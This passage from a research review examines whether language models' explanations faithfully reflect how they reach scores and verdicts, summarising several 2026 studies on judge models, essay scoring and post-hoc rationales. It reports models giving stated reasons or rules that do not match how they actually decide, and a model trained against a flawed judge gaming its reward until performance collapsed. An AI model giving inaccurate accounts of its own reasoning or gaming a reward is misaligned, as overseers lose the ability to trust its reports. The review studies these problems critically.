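| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
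| Qwen3-30B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

As with *TRACT*, the gains don't show that better reasons led to better verdicts, because the extra information from people could have improved the model's judgement directly. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model learned to include more of what people write in its reasons, but it gave verdicts that conflicted with them.

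Agreement with human reasons is therefore different from faithfulness. A model could learn to make the same comments as teachers while scoring essays by their length, so its rationales would be unfaithful despite their high consistency. A faithful rationale would mention length, and its consistency would be close to zero.

### Judges used to train other models

A judge that picks the right response for a poor reason may do more harm in training than in a test. If it favors bullet points, it will score well on a test where the better responses happen to have them. A model trained on that judge's choices can then add bullet points without improving its responses.

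*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge model's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation. Training that rewarded only the verdict raised this rate in five of six comparisons. For Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5% and the rate of mismatched reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When the judge was rewarded only if both its verdict and its reasons were right, accuracy was 76.3% and the mismatch rate was 29.2%.

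Qwen3-8B averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks before it was trained with the judges. It reached 59.4 with the 14-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts alone, and 61.7 with the judge also trained on reasons. A judge called RRM-32B was about as accurate as the original Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, but its reasons failed to match in 59.0% of its correct verdicts. Training with RRM-32B made Qwen3-8B's performance collapse, even though the reward kept rising.

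Across the judges, the benchmark average correlated at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the test set, with the share of cases in which both verdict and reasons were right. Its correlation with verdict accuracy alone was only 0.22 to 0.38. Much of this gap is due to one judge, RRM-32B. When we recalculate from the published averages for the other six, the correlations are 0.81 to 0.92 for verdict and reasons together and 0.65 to 0.81 for verdict accuracy. Counting the reasons still predicts training results better than verdict accuracy alone, but by a much smaller margin, and six judges are too few for a precise estimate.

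The reference explanations are another weakness, because Gemini-3-Pro wrote most of them after seeing the correct label and also decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest rate of mismatched reasons in the study, perhaps partly because it was grading itself against explanations it had mostly written. Lai and colleagues checked its matching decisions against human annotators, but a judge that gave a different valid reason could still be marked as mismatched.

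### Convincing reasons for wrong verdicts

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's wrong verdict can be caught because its explanation doesn't support it. The study used 12 judges and 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator chose the better response or declared a tie on each of five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness, and explained each choice.

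The team gave 390 of the judges' rationales to readers who could not see the responses, and asked which verdict each rationale supported. When the judge had disagreed with the human annotator, the readers said that 87% of the rationales supported the judge's verdict and only 2% supported the annotator's. An automatic method, applied to the whole collection except Yoruba, found that 65.8% of the rationales in such disagreements supported the judge's verdict, but it was less reliable than the readers.

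The rationales might simply have stated the verdict, so the researchers hid explicit statements of preference. The automatic method still classified 59.0% of the rationales for wrong verdicts as supporting the judge and 22.5% as supporting the annotator. A reader therefore can't rely on a contradiction between the rationale and the verdict to reveal a mistake.

These results don't show whether the rationales guided the wrong verdicts or justified verdicts that the judges had already reached. A verdict counted as wrong if the judge disagreed with one annotator, whose work a colleague reviewed, and many of the disagreements concerned ties.

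Writing rationales did not consistently improve the judges' accuracy. On a measure that gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts, rationales raised the average score by 1.4 points when judges assessed all five criteria together and lowered it by 1.5 points when they assessed each criterion separately. Much of the gain came from three weak judges that also became better at giving a readable verdict, while six of the other nine did worse.

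### Deleting the sentences that a model cites

If a model cites sentences as the basis for its score, researchers can delete them and ask for the score again. A large change suggests the sentences mattered. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (*From Scoring to Explanations*, 2026) ran this test on transcripts of mathematics lessons for which experts had rated the quality of the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7.

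The study used two kinds of scorer. Small models, such as BERT, learned from the expert ratings, and a method called SHAP estimated how much each sentence contributed to their scores. Large language models scored the lesson in response to one prompt and picked the ten most influential sentences in response to another. In both cases, the explanation came from the same network as the score. For the language models, the study tests how well they can identify influential sentences after scoring, since they did not write a rationale first.

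The researchers deleted the ten sentences one at a time and averaged the change in score. Because each change starts from the score left by the previous one, the average is the total change divided by ten:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{f(\text{full transcript}) - f(\text{transcript without the ten sentences})}{10}$$

This table compares the cited sentences with random sentences of similar length:

| Scorer | Who chose the sentences | Change per cited sentence | Change per random sentence |
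|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| DeBERTa large | SHAP | 0.005 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3-235B | The model itself | 0.039 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The model itself | 0.017 | −0.008 |
| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The results for models tested on their own sentences don't support Bueno and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the language models' choices. The average change was 0.018 for the eight small models and 0.017 for the nine language models, and Qwen3-235B's choices produced the largest change.

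The evidence is stronger when sentences chosen using one kind of scorer are deleted from the text given to the other. Deleting the sentences SHAP chose changed the small models' scores much more than deleting those the language models chose. This is partly expected, because SHAP chose its sentences by analysing those same small models. Deleting SHAP's top sentence also often changed the language models' scores, though further deletions had little additional effect.

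The measure can also miss influential sentences. Deleting an example of poor feedback should raise the score, and deleting an example of good feedback should lower it, so a list containing both could show almost no total change. The scores were also inaccurate. The best small model had an average error of 0.96 points, which is what giving every lesson the same score would produce, and all the language models did worse. An explanation can be faithful to how such a model scores lessons without revealing anything useful about teaching.

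### Stated rules that do not match the predictions

A stated rule allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can apply it themselves. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 sets of 60 labelled points, each described by two numbers. The model had to predict the labels of other points and explain the rule it had used. The researchers then used this rule to draw the boundary between labels.

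On 6 of 20 tasks, the model's predictions and its stated rule both matched the pattern in the data. On another 4, the predictions largely matched it but the rule did not. Neither matched on the remaining 10. The stated rule was therefore wrong on 4 of the 10 tasks where the model predicted well.

In separate runs on the same tasks, simple methods that label a point by its nearby examples matched about 91% of Claude's predictions. Claude may have made its predictions in a similar way and then described a neater rule, such as a circle or a diagonal line, but Garnelo and Czarnecki did not look inside the network to check.

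The 10 failures are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a model that actually followed the bad rule it stated would also get both the predictions and the rule wrong. To separate these cases, researchers would need to count how often each stated rule gives the same label as the model, whatever the true label is. The sorting into three groups also relied on how the boundaries looked and covered only one model.

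### Rationales written with the answer already known

Many training sets have correct answers but no reasoning, so developers often show a model the answer and ask it to write the reasoning. The essay comments in the study by Do and colleagues were written this way, as were the training rationales for enhancers and dementia. The method can produce false claims, as it did in the synthetic retail rationales. In addition, a model trained on these rationales will not have the answer when it writes its own.

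Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a known answer shapes the rationale written for it. One measure counts distinctive words from the answer that reappear in the rationale. Another tests how much easier it is for a model to predict the answer when it is given the rationale.

Their remaining measure, trajectory anchoring, uses entropy to compare how uncertain the model is about each next token with and without the answer:

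$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H(\text{next token} \mid \text{question, text so far}) - H(\text{next token} \mid \text{question, answer, text so far})\Big]$$

Suppose the next word in an essay comment is equally likely to be "strong" or "weak", so its entropy is 1 bit. If knowing that the essay received a 4 raises the chance of "strong" to 90%, the entropy falls by 0.53 bits, to 0.47. The score has influenced the comment even though the comment never mentions it.

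A natural remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. The team compared this with asking the model to outline the kinds of steps first, such as planning, inference and checking, without giving any results. The scores are rescaled, and lower ones mean less dependence on the answer:

| Instruction | Answer words in the text | Trajectory anchoring | Answer predictable from the text |
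|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the visible signs of it but increased its influence on word choice. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who can't stop thinking of a white bear after being told not to. They suggest the model has to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it, though they did not test this by examining the network's internals. The outline reduced all three scores but did not remove the dependence on the answer, since the model could still see it throughout.

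Training on rationales written with the answer already known can make a model less accurate. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition before training, 33.3% after training on ordinary rationales of this kind, and 44.2% after training on outlined rationales from a model specially trained to write them.

We can't attribute the whole fall to the known answers. The questions came from general chatbot conversations and contained little competition mathematics, so training on them might have lowered the score anyway. A smaller comparison on general questions included rationales written without the answer. Training on those gave a score of 45.2, compared with 44.0 for ordinary rationales written with the answer known, 48.2 for outlined ones and 55.1 for outlined ones from the specially trained model. In this comparison, showing the answer lowered the score only slightly, and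 a good outline raised it by more than that.

### Reviewing a prediction with an imperfect rationale

When a model writes that an essay repeats its evidence in the second paragraph, the teacher can check that claim by reading the paragraph, even if the comment did not produce the score. The *PRIMEAPE* results suggest that reviewers should check such claims against the essay, since checking whether the comments fit the score would catch few mistakes.

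Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TLRD*, designed rationales for this kind of review. A large model received a row of data, its correct label, similar cases and statistics for the whole dataset, and explained the label under fixed headings. A smaller model then learned to write both the explanation and the label from the row alone. For one loan applicant, the smaller model wrote that a certain document was on file for 77.8% of people who defaulted and 70.4% of those who did not. It had no access to those statistics at the time, so it may have reproduced them incorrectly, but a lender could check them against its records.

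The fixed headings also improved prediction. In predicting people's occupations from their dating profiles, Qwen3-8B scored 55.6 out of 100 after learning from rationales with fixed headings and 51.9 after learning from free-form ones. The best standard method without a language model scored 58.9. Liang and colleagues recommend their system only as an aid to human decisions, because the large model may justify a correct label with an irrelevant pattern.

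Developers could avoid misleading rationales by training on labels alone, but the model may then lose the ability to explain anything. Liang and colleagues report that such models tend to output only a label and no longer write explanations reliably. *CLSGen* (2026) tracked this decline and found that the model's text began to get worse as soon as training on labels started. After the 11th pass through the data, the model could write almost nothing meaningful.

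A model trained without rationales doesn't necessarily lose the ability to write them. The multi-task model in the retail study could still write a short one when asked. A developer could also keep a copy of the original model to write the explanations, but that copy would be explaining a different model's prediction.
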